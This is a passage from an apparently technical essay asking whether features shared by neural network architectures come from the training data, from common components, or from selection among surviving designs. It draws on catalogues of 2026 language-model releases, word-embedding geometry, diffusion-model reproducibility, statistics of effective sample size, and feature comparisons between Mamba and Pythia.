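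The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is usually AdamW or Muon. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second so that all weights move at similar rates. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once and evens out the update so that no single direction dominates. The web page *LLM Architecture Evolution* lists Muon as the optimiser of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. Muon is suited only to weights that form matrices, so it works for transformers, which consist mostly of matrices, but not for designs that store their parameters in another form.

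Nearly all these networks also learn to predict the next token on similar mixtures of web text, code and books. A transformer predicts every position of a training text in one pass, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields about 1,000 training signals at once. A competing architecture has to match this on the same budget, and the older recurrent networks do not.

Linear recurrent networks avoid the problem because their steps merge. If the state follows $S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + b_t$, where $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the current input, then two steps together give

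$$S_{t+1} = (A_{t+1}A_t)\,S_{t-1} + (A_{t+1}b_t + b_{t+1}),$$

which has the same form as one step. Hardware can merge tokens 1 and 2 while it merges 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. A text of 65,536 tokens takes 16 rounds. The nonlinear gate of a GRU prevents this, because two merged steps make a more complicated formula than one, and the formula grows with every merge.

Merrill and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone will find a shortcut that lets nonlinear recurrent networks run as fast as transformers. They prove that these networks can solve problems that no highly parallel computer can solve as fast as a transformer runs, given standard but unproven assumptions in complexity theory. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, they give the number of sequential steps as proportional to 16 to 20 for a transformer and 256 to 400 for a nonlinear network with modest numerical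 precision. Linear networks need only slightly more steps than transformers. These figures describe idealised circuits and leave out constant factors, so they indicate how the number of steps grows with text length rather than how long a particular chip would take.

The property that makes nonlinear recurrent networks hard to train in parallel also lets them carry out computations that are difficult for the surviving designs. Merrill and colleagues trained several designs to work out whether two points in a graph are connected, and only the nonlinear recurrent networks did well. On another task, multiplying a long chain of matrices, the nonlinear networks and the more flexible linear ones succeeded, while transformers and Mamba failed. If a trait depends on the ability to do such computations, a sample of fast-training networks won't contain it.

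### Comparison with a tuned transformer

A new design that trains well still has to match a transformer that thousands of people have been improving since 2017. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and others reimplemented many published modifications of the transformer in a shared setting. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, and some of the reported gains seemed to depend on details of the original implementation. Comparison with the transformer therefore removes some designs that were never really better, but it can also remove designs because of the model size at which they were tested. Tay and others compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) and found that the best one can change as the models grow.

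Comparing finished models doesn't settle the matter either. Raschka points out that datasets, training techniques and settings vary widely between language models and are often poorly documented. The developers of OLMo 2, for example, moved its normalisation layers and added normalisation inside attention. Training became more stable, but their published comparison tested both changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

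Genesys applies the same kind of comparison under more controlled conditions. Its budget allows about 1,000 models at the smallest size, 14 million weights, and five at the largest, 350 million. Each design's fitness score is its average performance on a set of benchmark tasks at the sizes tested so far, and the system mostly builds new proposals on designs with high scores. This saves a lot of computation if small models predict how large ones perform. But if rankings change with size, as Tay and others found, a design that scores poorly at small sizes and improves with scale may never reach the larger tests.

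Cheng and colleagues also ran a version that ignored the experimental results and picked parent designs at random. Over the first 300 designs, average fitness rose by 4.10% with selection and 2.20% without it. Over 500 designs, the figures were 5.87% and 1.69%. Selection also reduced the error rate during training and evaluation, which was 8.61% compared with 27.31% in the random version. New designs apparently inherited the ability to train smoothly from parents that had already done so.

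In the family tree that grew under selection, a small number of designs were parents to many others, a pattern Cheng and colleagues call "hubness". A sample from the end of the search would therefore contain many closely related designs. Even the random version was far from an unfiltered sample of possible networks, because it used the same five starting designs and the same checker.

After more than a thousand attempts, the search found only a small improvement on the transformer. At 350 million weights, Geogate, a transformer with a modified attention mechanism, had the best average across nine benchmarks. It scored 61.81%, compared with 61.78% for the plain GPT design and 49.49% for random guessing. Cheng and colleagues stress that the new designs matched or beat the five starting designs on six of the nine benchmarks, but those results are spread over several designs.

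How much a search of this kind loses depends on its memory. Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTreeNAD*, analyse automated searches for image classifiers. In a greedy search, the current design produces several variants, the best of them becomes the next parent, and the others get no further development. Yu and colleagues keep every design and judge each one by the best results among itself and all its descendants:

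$$V(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{[i]} .$$

Here $x_{[1]}, x_{[2]}, \dots$ are the scores in the family of design $s$, from highest to lowest, and $k$ is a fixed fraction of the family's size. When a favoured branch produces disappointing results, the search can return to a neglected one. In a controlled test on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, this method found better classifiers than greedy search did, which is evidence that greedy search abandons some designs too early.

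Human research lies somewhere in between. Old designs remain in the literature and some, like recurrent networks, come back into use, but few people work on a design once others have replaced it.

### Chips and software

A design that matches a transformer on paper may still run badly on the available machines. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this problem the hardware lottery. The term also covers any idea that wins because it suits the available software and hardware, not because it is better than the alternatives.

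Hooker's main case is deep learning. By the end of the 1980s researchers had backpropagation, the method for computing gradients, and deep convolutional networks, but most of the field did not accept deep networks as promising for about three more decades. Hooker attributes much of the delay to the ordinary processors of the time, which handled complex sequences of instructions well but moved data to and from memory through a narrow channel. A neural network consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which need a lot of data at once. In the 2000s researchers began to use graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games and animation. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

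Until then, an observer could reasonably have concluded that deep networks didn't work. We can recognise that mistake because deep networks eventually got suitable hardware. An idea that still lacks such hardware looks like an ordinary failure. Hooker's possible example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotation and the arrangement of parts better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on other chips, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model.

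She therefore shows that the filter can reject a good idea, but not how often it does. She also expects the problem to grow, because designers increasingly specialise chips for the operations that today's commercial networks use. A new chip costs tens of millions of dollars and takes two to three years to develop, so its designers design for architectures that already have customers.

### Large runs and the common stack

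The largest models in the Genesys experiment have 350 million weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, about 8,000 times as many. Few organisations can pay for a training run of that size, and those that can have good reason to avoid designs that have only worked in small models, because the financial risk is large.

Most developers therefore start from parts that have already worked at scale. Open language models after 2023 share many of the choices in Meta's LLaMA, whose weights were widely available. They usually normalise before each step with RMSNorm, the root-mean-square rescaling described earlier. Their feed-forward layers are of a type called SwiGLU, in which one set of values acts as a gate on another. Rotary position embeddings tell the model where each token is by rotating the query and key vectors through an angle proportional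 to position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the match between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q \cdot (R_{n-m}\,k),$$

so it depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand in the text.

Raschka notes that, apart from refinements of this kind, the flagship models of 2024 and 2025 are still very similar to GPT-2, from 2019. Some of the refinements became standard because they reduce computing costs. In grouped-query attention, for example, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. Several tests found that this hardly changes quality, although DeepSeek's own tests found that it does somewhat worse than giving each query head its own keys and values. When several laboratories independently choose such a part, they may be doing so to save memory, and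 their agreement may be little evidence of how best to model language.

By late 2026 more models departed from the standard stack. Raschka's online catalogue, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, has 93 entries dated between January and 23 November 2026. Of these, 51 are mixture-of-experts models, 14 are dense transformers, and 28 are hybrids that replace many of the attention layers with something else. Fifteen of the hybrids use gated delta layers, a kind of linear recurrence, and seven use Mamba layers. One hybrid, Kimi K3, has 69 linear layers and 24 attention layers. Developers have also dropped position information from some layers, and a few models run the same group of layers two or three times with shared weights.

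These releases are evidence against the idea that only transformers survive. An alternative to attention can reach the largest scale, and Alibaba's Qwen team moved its hybrid design from a side project into its main series in February 2026. But the hybrids keep some attention layers, and all 93 entries use at least some attention. Attention-free models exist outside the catalogue's 2026 entries. Merrill and colleagues note that developers have trained RWKV-7, a linear recurrent network, at large scale. Developers have also released diffusion language models, though none is among the 93. Most of these use a transformer without the mask on future tokens, so they differ from the usual design more in their training task than in their components.

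Some developers have returned to full attention after adopting an alternative. The Chinese company MiniMax had used linear attention, but *LLM Architecture Evolution* records that it went back to full attention in its M2 model. Raschka's entry for a later version, M2.5, says that MiniMax avoided linear-attention hybrids deliberately. In June 2026 MiniMax changed its design again with M3, in which 57 of the 60 layers use sparse attention, a method that looks back at only some of the earlier tokens. So a design can pass every earlier step and still disappear at the next release. A return to full attention doesn't prove that it was the better choice, because quality, cost and the state of the software can each lead a company to change its mind.

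The 93 entries also contain fewer than 93 independent designs. Three share the Kimi K3 backbone, and another three share the backbone of its predecessor, Kimi K2. One German-English model reuses an NVIDIA architecture unchanged. A researcher who found the same feature in all 93 entries would therefore have tested fewer than 93 independent architectures.

### Weights, tools and reports

Outside researchers may be unable to study an architecture in use because its owner keeps the weights private. Companies that sell access to their best models often disclose little about the design, so researchers work mainly on open releases, and catalogues such as Raschka's have the same limit. If closed models had unusual architectures, neither the research nor the catalogues would show it.

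The available tools also limit which architectures get studied. Much of the software for looking inside language models was developed around transformers and gives researchers access to attention heads, feed-forward neurons and the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba has hardly any counterpart to the feed-forward neurons. Newer releases create a similar problem even though they keep attention. At least nine of the 2026 entries in Raschka's catalogue, including DeepSeek V4, carry several residual streams or branches side by side. A method such as SharedSAE, which compares models through their single residual stream, would first need a rule for choosing or combining them. Researchers short of time will probably go back to a model that their tools already support. We can't easily measure how many designs are excluded this way, because there is no record of studies that nobody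 started.

The last choice is which findings to publish. A curve detector that appears in four networks is easier to present than a neuron with no counterpart elsewhere. Olah and colleagues did describe awkward cases, including a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, but their examples of features that recur across networks are easy to interpret. Reporting the whole distribution corrects for this selection. Bricken and colleagues gave the median correlation for all features alongside the much higher one for Arabic script, which on its own would lead readers to overestimate the agreement.

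The largest collection of evidence about which parts of an architecture matter has gone through these same steps. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, gathered 935 ablations from 161 papers. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component of a finished model and measure the effect. Among the 568 ablations that removed a component entirely, 68% made performance worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. Spiro, an independent researcher, compares this pattern with the effects of mutations in viruses, yeast and fruit flies, and concludes that architectures and organisms evolve according to the same statistical laws. He reconstructed the data for most of the organisms from published summaries.

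Spiro warns that published ablations "may overrepresent successful architectures." Researchers run ablations on models that work, so designs that never trained have no ablation results. Authors also tend to publish ablations to justify the parts they added. All 23 removals of a Mamba component in the collection made performance worse. Spiro interprets this as a sign of a compact design in which every part is critical, but the same result would appear if authors left out the tests in which a part turned out to be useless.

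Spiro's data collection supports the same conclusion. He took 140 ablations by hand from landmark papers, all of them removals, and none improved performance. A language model extracted the other 795, and 15.3% of them showed an improvement. Spiro attributes the difference to substitutions, which only the automated set included. But removals in the automated set must have helped in about 17% of cases to produce the overall figure of 13%, so substitutions can't explain the difference. Either well-known papers report tidier results than ordinary ones, or the automated extraction made mistakes. One possible source of mistakes is the effect-size formula, which subtracts the original score from the new one. The sign would have to be reversed for measures where lower is better, such as error rate, but Spiro's description of the method doesn't mention this.

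Spiro also counted how often different groups independently invented the same component. He lists 14 components with three to five inventions each, including attention, normalisation and gating. If the inventions were independent, that would suggest the components solve a problem any good network has to solve. When he requires the inventions to come from different fields and share no authors, attention and normalisation still have four origins each. However, machine-learning researchers read papers from other fields and attend the same conferences, so a group with no shared authors may still have borrowed the idea. Spiro therefore calls his counts "upper bounds".

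The record of inventions also has gaps. Spiro's catalogue covers 125 named architectures up to 2024, and he estimates from its growth curve that the total will level off at about 142. But he dates the last new variant of the recurrent network to 2015, although RWKV and xLSTM, two recurrent designs for language, appeared in 2023 and 2024. A catalogue that misses such designs will make it look as if fewer architectures remain to be invented than really do.

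## Three reasons surviving architectures can agree: data, shared parts and selection

Suppose researchers examine ten released language models with different architectures and find that each represents the months of the year as points on a circle, in calendar order. Three causes could produce this agreement, separately or together.

- **Data.** Text about months has a regularity, and any network that learns to predict text well picks it up.
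- **Shared parts.** The ten designs have a component in common, such as the residual stream, and that component pushes the representation into this form.
- **Selection.** Designs that form the circle pass the selection filter more often than designs that don't, so the circle is more common among the survivors than it was among the candidates.

The three causes lead to different predictions about an architecture outside the sample. Consider a recurrent network without a residual stream that someone trained on the same text and then abandoned. If the data produce the circle, this network also has it, provided it learned enough about months, and removing seasonal patterns from the text would remove the circle from every network. If the residual stream produces the circle, the abandoned network lacks it but would gain it if given a residual stream. If selection explains the agreement, the best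 estimate of the chance that this network has the circle is the rate among candidate architectures in general, which may be low.

Unlike data and shared parts, selection can explain why so many networks in the sample have the circle, but not how any one of them came to have it.

### Data

The circle of months is a real finding. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often words appear near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. The quantity

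$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Word embedding methods such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, approximately solve $M \approx WW^\top$, where the rows of $W$ are the word vectors. In other words, the dot product of two vectors reproduces the association between the two words.

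For months, the association depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March are associated about as strongly as June and August. In a table with this symmetry, each row is the row above shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. Up to an overall scale, the vector for month $i$ is therefore

$$w_i = \left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\;\dots\right).$$

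The first two coordinates trace a circle. If the association fades exponentially with distance, the amplitudes are $a_n = \sqrt{2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2)}$, which shrink as $n$ grows, where a larger $\sigma$ means slower fading. With $\sigma = 1$, the second wave has about half the amplitude of the first, so a plot of the two largest components shows the circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples in further dimensions. The same argument gives an open curve for historical years, which do not wrap around.

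Karkada and colleagues computed $M$ from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and obtained the vectors directly from $M$. The vectors for months formed a circle and those for years an open curve. The theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, though usually not their absolute size. The departures from theory also came from the text. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that the symmetry between years breaks down. They found similar shapes in the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a transformer from Google with two billion weights.

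They also removed every association between months from the table, and the circle remained. Many other words are associated with particular seasons. "Ski", for example, occurs near "December" more often than near "August". A table of only the months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the calendar order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

Word embeddings have no layers, attention or residual stream, so the circle does not require any of them. This is good evidence that the data are enough to produce the circle in at least one design very unlike a transformer. Karkada and colleagues go further and suggest that "task-agnostic and architecture-agnostic principles" largely govern the geometry of representations. But their evidence covers only word embeddings and two transformers from one developer, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, which descends from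 the Gemma 3 family.

The appendix to Karkada and colleagues' paper contains a reason for caution. Many embedding methods learn two sets of vectors, one for words and one for their contexts, and fit $M \approx WW'^\top$. For any invertible matrix $A$, the pair $WA$ and $W'A^{-\top}$ fits the data exactly as well, so $A$ could stretch the circle of months into a thin ellipse without changing any prediction. The paper removes this ambiguity by assuming a particular starting point for training. So the text determines which months are associated, but whether they lie on a circle depends on the details of training. A new architecture could learn the same associations and store them in another shape.

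### Agreement between image generators

The other main evidence that the data explains the agreement comes from diffusion models, which generate images. Engineers train these models to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and apply the model repeatedly. If the procedure adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the picture a given model produces.

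Simon and colleagues base their remark about near-identical pictures on three such models, two built on a U-Net (a convolutional design that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again) and one on a transformer. The experiment comes from *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which compared seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each pair of models, the researchers generated images from the same 10,000 starting noises and counted how often a copy-detection program rated the two results as near-copies. For the least similar pair, this happened 70% of the time.

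There is a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Given a noisy image $y$, the answer that minimises the training error is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind it,

$$D^{*}(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y],$$

and this average depends on the data and the amount of noise, but not on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues found that generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, did not agree with each other in this way. Neither did variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images and decode them again. These methods leave the network free to choose which noise goes with which picture, much as the matrix $A$ leaves the shape of a word embedding free. The data therefore produce agreement only when the training objective leaves a single best answer.

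The argument has a gap, however, because the best possible denoiser for a finite training set reproduces the training images. A model that makes new pictures has missed that optimum, and two models that make the same new picture must have missed it in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues found that large models trained on few images agreed because they had all memorised the same images. Models trained on many images also agreed, but on new pictures, which the team took as a sign that the models had learned the distribution behind the training set.

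Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, tested how much of this agreement comes from simple statistics of the data. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 photographs of faces. From the same noise, the four models made similar pictures, closer to each other than to the nearest training photographs. A linear denoiser, which can use only the mean and covariance of the pixels, made similar pictures too. When the researchers split the data so that the two sets differed in mean or variance along one direction, the models agreed markedly less. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the agreement changed with it. But the linear account is incomplete, because across individual pictures the correlation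 between closeness to the linear prediction and agreement between models trained on the two sets was only 0.24.

Architecture also affected agreement in these experiments. When Zhang and colleagues used the models to fill in missing parts of images, models of the same type still agreed, but agreement between U-Nets and transformers dropped notably. The team suspects that this task gives the networks inputs unlike their training data. If so, the data determine the networks' behavior only on inputs similar to those they were trained on.

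Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, found that small changes to a single design made large differences. They trained five versions of the U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started them from the same noise. The standard version, with three pooling layers (steps that shrink the image), made fairly realistic new faces. The version with four pooling layers mostly copied its training images, and the version with two made distorted faces. A version with fewer channels lost sharpness, and one that treated the image as if its opposite edges were joined ignored where in the picture things belong.

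The training set had only a thousand images, which may be too few to produce the agreement on new pictures that Zhang and colleagues saw with large datasets. More data might bring the five versions closer together. But the experiment still points to a selection problem. The seven models in the earlier comparison were popular designs that engineers had already adjusted until they made good pictures. Discarding the versions with poor results from Levine and Weiss's five would also leave a more uniform group, even though all five were trained on the same data.

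### Selection

Let $p$ be the share of candidate architectures that have the trait. Let $s_1$ be the probability that a candidate with the trait survives the filter, and $s_0$ the probability for a candidate without it. Survivors with the trait make up a fraction $p s_1$ of all candidates, and survivors without it a fraction $(1-p)s_0$. The share of survivors that have the trait is therefore

$$q = \frac{p\,s_1}{p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0}.$$

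Suppose $p = 0.3$, $s_1 = 0.2$ and $s_0 = 0.005$. Out of 1,000 candidates, 300 have the trait and 60 of those survive. Of the 700 without it, three or four survive. About 94% of survivors then have the trait, compared with 30% of candidates. Ten survivors chosen independently all have the trait with probability $0.945^{10} \approx 0.57$. For ten candidates chosen before the filter, the probability is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million.

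These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured $p$, $s_1$ or $s_0$ for any internal trait, because that would require looking inside designs that their inventors dropped. What the example establishes is that unanimous agreement among survivors is compatible with a trait that most candidates lack. It also shows how strong the filter must be. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{s_1}{s_0},$$

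so only the ratio of the survival rates matters, and here it is 40. With a ratio of 4, the share among survivors would be 63%, and ten agreements out of ten would have a probability of only about 1%. A weak preference for the trait can't explain a long run of agreement between independent cases.

A ratio of 40 can build up over the many decisions a design faces, from the first small trial to the choice of which models to study, because the ratios multiply. If six successive steps each favoured designs with the trait by a factor of 1.85, the combined ratio would be about 40. This can happen without anyone knowing that the trait exists, as long as designs with it tend to train more smoothly or run faster on the available chips.

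We can now define *manufactured* universality as the amount by which the filter raises the share of networks with the trait:

$$G = q - p = \frac{p(1-p)(s_1 - s_0)}{p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0}.$$

In the example, $G$ is about 0.64. It is zero if the trait makes no difference to survival ($s_1 = s_0$), or if every candidate has the trait or none does. If the trait makes survival less likely, $G$ is negative and the trait is rarer among survivors than among candidates. The ability to multiply long chains of matrices may be such a trait. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, nonlinear recurrent networks learned it and transformers did not.

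The size of $G$ depends on which designs count as candidates. Suppose no network can reach a useful loss without the trait. If the candidates include every design anyone has tried, those without the trait fail, and $G$ can be large. If the candidates include only designs that can reach a useful loss with enough resources, they all have the trait and $G$ is zero. The claim "all competent networks have the trait" is then sound, and selection is misleading only if the claim is extended to all networks.

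Agreement produced by selection is still real. In the example, the next design to pass the same filter has a 94% chance of having the trait, which is useful to someone who builds safety monitors for deployed models. The chance is 30% for a design chosen at random from the candidates and about 26% for one that the filter rejected. The 94% depends on the filter and is not a general property of neural networks. If a new kind of chip raised the survival rate of designs without the trait tenfold, to 0.05, the share of later survivors with the trait would fall to 63%.

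### Shared parts and the number of independent cases

The calculation for ten survivors assumed that they were independent, but released models are not, as the shared backbones among the 2026 releases showed. Spiro estimates that AI architecture has about 20 independent lineages, each a major research group, while biology has millions of species.

Biologists have long faced this problem when they compare species to find out whether two traits, such as body size and brain size, go together. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that the usual statistical tests assume independent data points, while species that descend from common ancestors are "manifestly nonindependent", so the tests overstate how significant a result is. His worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. One group is high on both traits and the other is low on both,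 so a plot shows a strong correlation. Yet the difference between the groups may have arisen only once, soon after their ancestors separated. In that case the data are closer to two independent points than to 40, and any two points lie on a straight line.

Felsenstein's remedy was to compare close relatives with each other. If two sister species have trait values $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ measure how much change one would expect along each branch since they separated, the quantity

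$$\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

reflects only what happened after the split. Working down the tree in this way turns 40 species into 39 independent comparisons, provided that the tree is known and that traits drift roughly at random. The equivalent for neural networks is a pair of designs that differ in one part, such as an LSTM with and without a residual connection. The method is harder to apply to architectures as a whole, because they don't form a branching tree. A hybrid model can take its recurrent layers from one line of work and its attention layers from another.

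A cruder correction needs no tree. Suppose $n$ networks each give a measurement with variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of measurements has correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr].$$

An average of $m$ independent measurements would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be as informative:

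$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

With ten networks and $r = 0.6$, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $10/6.4$, or about 1.6. Adding more related networks hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 1.67 here, so even a thousand would provide less evidence than two independent networks.

The effect on a universality claim is large. Suppose all the networks in a sample have the trait, and let $e$ be the unknown rate of exceptions in the population. The largest $e$ that is still compatible with no exceptions in $m$ independent cases, at 95% confidence, satisfies $(1-e)^m = 0.05$. For ten independent networks that gives 26%, so at least 74% of the population probably has the trait. For 1.6 effective cases it gives about 85%, which is almost no information. The bound for ten agreeing networks depends on the correlation as follows:

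| Correlation $r$ | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ is exact for the variance of an average but approximate for a count of exceptions, where it requires a fractional number of cases. Two explicit models of the dependence show roughly how large the error is. If the rate of agreement varies from sample to sample according to a beta distribution, with $r = 0.6$, the bound is about 82%. If instead the ten networks all copy one outcome with probability 0.6 and are otherwise fully independent, the bound is about 92%.

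The value 0.6 is an assumption, not a measurement, and the right value depends on both the trait and the population. Two transformers may be certain to agree on a trait that follows from having a residual stream, and be nearly independent on one that depends on their training text. The population matters because $r$ describes how much more alike two networks in the sample are than two drawn independently from the population the claim is about. Ten transformers may be a fair sample for a claim about transformers but a very small one for a claim about all trainable networks.

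Published correlations between models can't simply be used as $r$. In a companion study, Spiro collected forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were already known, and their errors correlated at 0.77. That figure measures how the models' errors vary together across questions. Estimating $r$ for an internal trait would require comparing the trait's presence across related and unrelated architectures, including some that lack it.

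### What climate scientists found

Climate modelling has the same kind of sample. Research centres around the world run large simulations of the atmosphere and ocean, and scientists commonly average the results. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate panel, explained that the average should beat individual models to the extent that their errors are independent, and reported that it does beat them. The condition matters. If the errors were fully independent, the typical error of an average of $N$ models would fall as $1/\sqrt{N}$. If each pair of errors has correlation $r$, the average keeps a fraction

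$$\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{N}}$$

of a single model's typical error. With $r = 0.5$, that fraction never falls below 71%, however many models one adds.

In a presentation, Knutti (2007) compared the actual error of such averages with the $1/\sqrt{N}$ curve and found that a large fraction of the error remained even with many models of similar quality. He called the collection an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning that it consists of whatever models exist and is not a designed sample. The ensemble then had 23 models from 16 institutions, so some institutions had contributed more than one.

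In the same year, Tebaldi and Knutti, in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, reviewed methods for deriving probabilities from such collections. They warned that the collections are small, that it is unclear how they sample the space of possible models, and that they often miss extreme behaviour. In 2013, Knutti and others published a genealogy of climate models. Most models in the newer generation had strong ties to their predecessors, and ideas and code had passed between some of them. The poorest older models had also disappeared, so both selection and common descent had affected the sample.

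Climate scientists can detect an error that all their models share by comparing simulations with the observed climate. Researchers have no known correct representation of the months to check ten language models against, so when all ten agree, they can't tell from the agreement alone whether it comes from a common design or whether each model learned the representation independently.

Researchers can estimate which models are related. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 305 language models from 153 organisations the same 600 prompts, 100 from each of six test collections. They converted each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning, compressed the vectors, and used the distances between models to build an evolutionary tree with methods from biology. The tree matched the models' release dates and the field's move towards decoder-only transformers, which predict a text one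 token at a time. The method also found undocumented relationships, so it is a good way to find concealed copies in a sample.

The family tree from Wu and colleagues is less suitable for measuring how independent architectures are. It is based on behaviour, and two models of unrelated design can behave alike because they learned from similar text. Using the tree to discount an agreement in behaviour would be circular, since that agreement is why the models count as relatives. A family tree for testing architectural claims would have to come from the designs themselves and the history of who borrowed what.

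### How the causes combine

Selection can spread a trait without acting on it. Suppose 30% of candidate designs have a residual stream, and that these survive with probability 0.2 while the others survive with probability 0.005, because deep networks without one are hard to train. About 94% of the survivors then have a residual stream. Suppose also that a network with a residual stream develops the trait 90% of the time and a network without one 10% of the time. Then 34% of the candidates have the trait, against

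$$0.945\times 0.9 + 0.055\times 0.1 \approx 86\%$$

of the survivors. Engineers selected for trainability alone, and the trait came along with the part that provided it. In this case asking whether selection or the shared part produced the agreement has no single answer. The part explains why each network has the trait, and selection explains why so many networks have the part.

The same mechanism makes unanimous agreement less informative than either calculation alone suggests. The 0.57 probability that ten survivors all agree assumes they are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.6, the probability under the beta model is about 0.87. Agreement among all ten is then likely, even though only 30% of candidates had the trait.

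The data also interact with the parts, because which regularities in the data affect a network depends on what its architecture can use. Without seasons in the text, there would be no circle of months for any component to encourage. Levine and Weiss found that a U-Net trained on the same photographs generated copies, distorted faces or realistic new faces, depending on its settings. Their theory explains why for the simplest case, a denoiser restricted to linear operations. Such a denoiser generates images from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the data, so two datasets that share those statistics give identical results, however much they differ otherwise.

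If the data are the main cause, the rejected candidates should have the trait too, so $p$ would be close to 1 and $G$ close to 0. The best support for this so far is a trait that appears in very different designs trained on the same data, as the circle of months does in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B. Finding a trait in two such designs is stronger evidence than finding it in ten similar transformers, although word2vec and its relatives also survived an earlier competition between ways of representing words.

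## State-space models compared with transformers

Mamba offers a good test of whether language models share traits because they use attention. It has no attention layers, and several released versions have a transformer counterpart of similar size that was trained on the same text with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). If a trait appears in both models in a pair, attention isn't necessary for it. The trait could still come from the training text or from any part that the two designs share.

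### Matching features one by one

Wang and colleagues made what they believe was the first comparison of this kind using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers and about 160 million weights, with Mamba-130M, a state-space model with 24 layers and about 130 million weights. Both were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and both represent each token by 768 numbers. The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer and recorded each feature's activity over a million tokens of web text.

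For each Pythia feature $i$, they searched for the Mamba feature whose activity followed it most closely:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\!\left(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right),$$

where $v$ is the list of a feature's values over the million tokens. The average of $\rho_i$ was 0.74. To interpret this number, they repeated the search in two easier cases. Between Pythia and a second Pythia with a different training seed, the average was 0.76. Between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia, it was 0.81.

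Even a network compared with itself scores well below 1, because SAE training is partly random. Mamba's score is 0.26 below a perfect match. Changing only the SAEs accounts for 0.19 of that gap, a new seed for the language model adds 0.05, and a new architecture adds 0.02. Correlations aren't additive, so this breakdown is only a rough guide, but it suggests that changing the architecture mattered less than the noise in the method.

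Individual features also varied widely around these averages. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba match above 0.95, and for more than 60%, the Mamba score was close to the second-Pythia score. Matches also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia usually had its best match near layer 8 of Mamba. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 169-million-weight version of RWKV, the linear recurrent network, and found nearly the same pattern with slightly lower scores. They don't conclude that Mamba is closer to transformers than RWKV is, because the SAE training could explain the difference.

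The gap of 0.02 may slightly understate the difference, because the search had more chances to find a good match in Mamba. Mamba has twice as many layers, so the search covered 589,824 Mamba features but only 294,912 features of the second Pythia.

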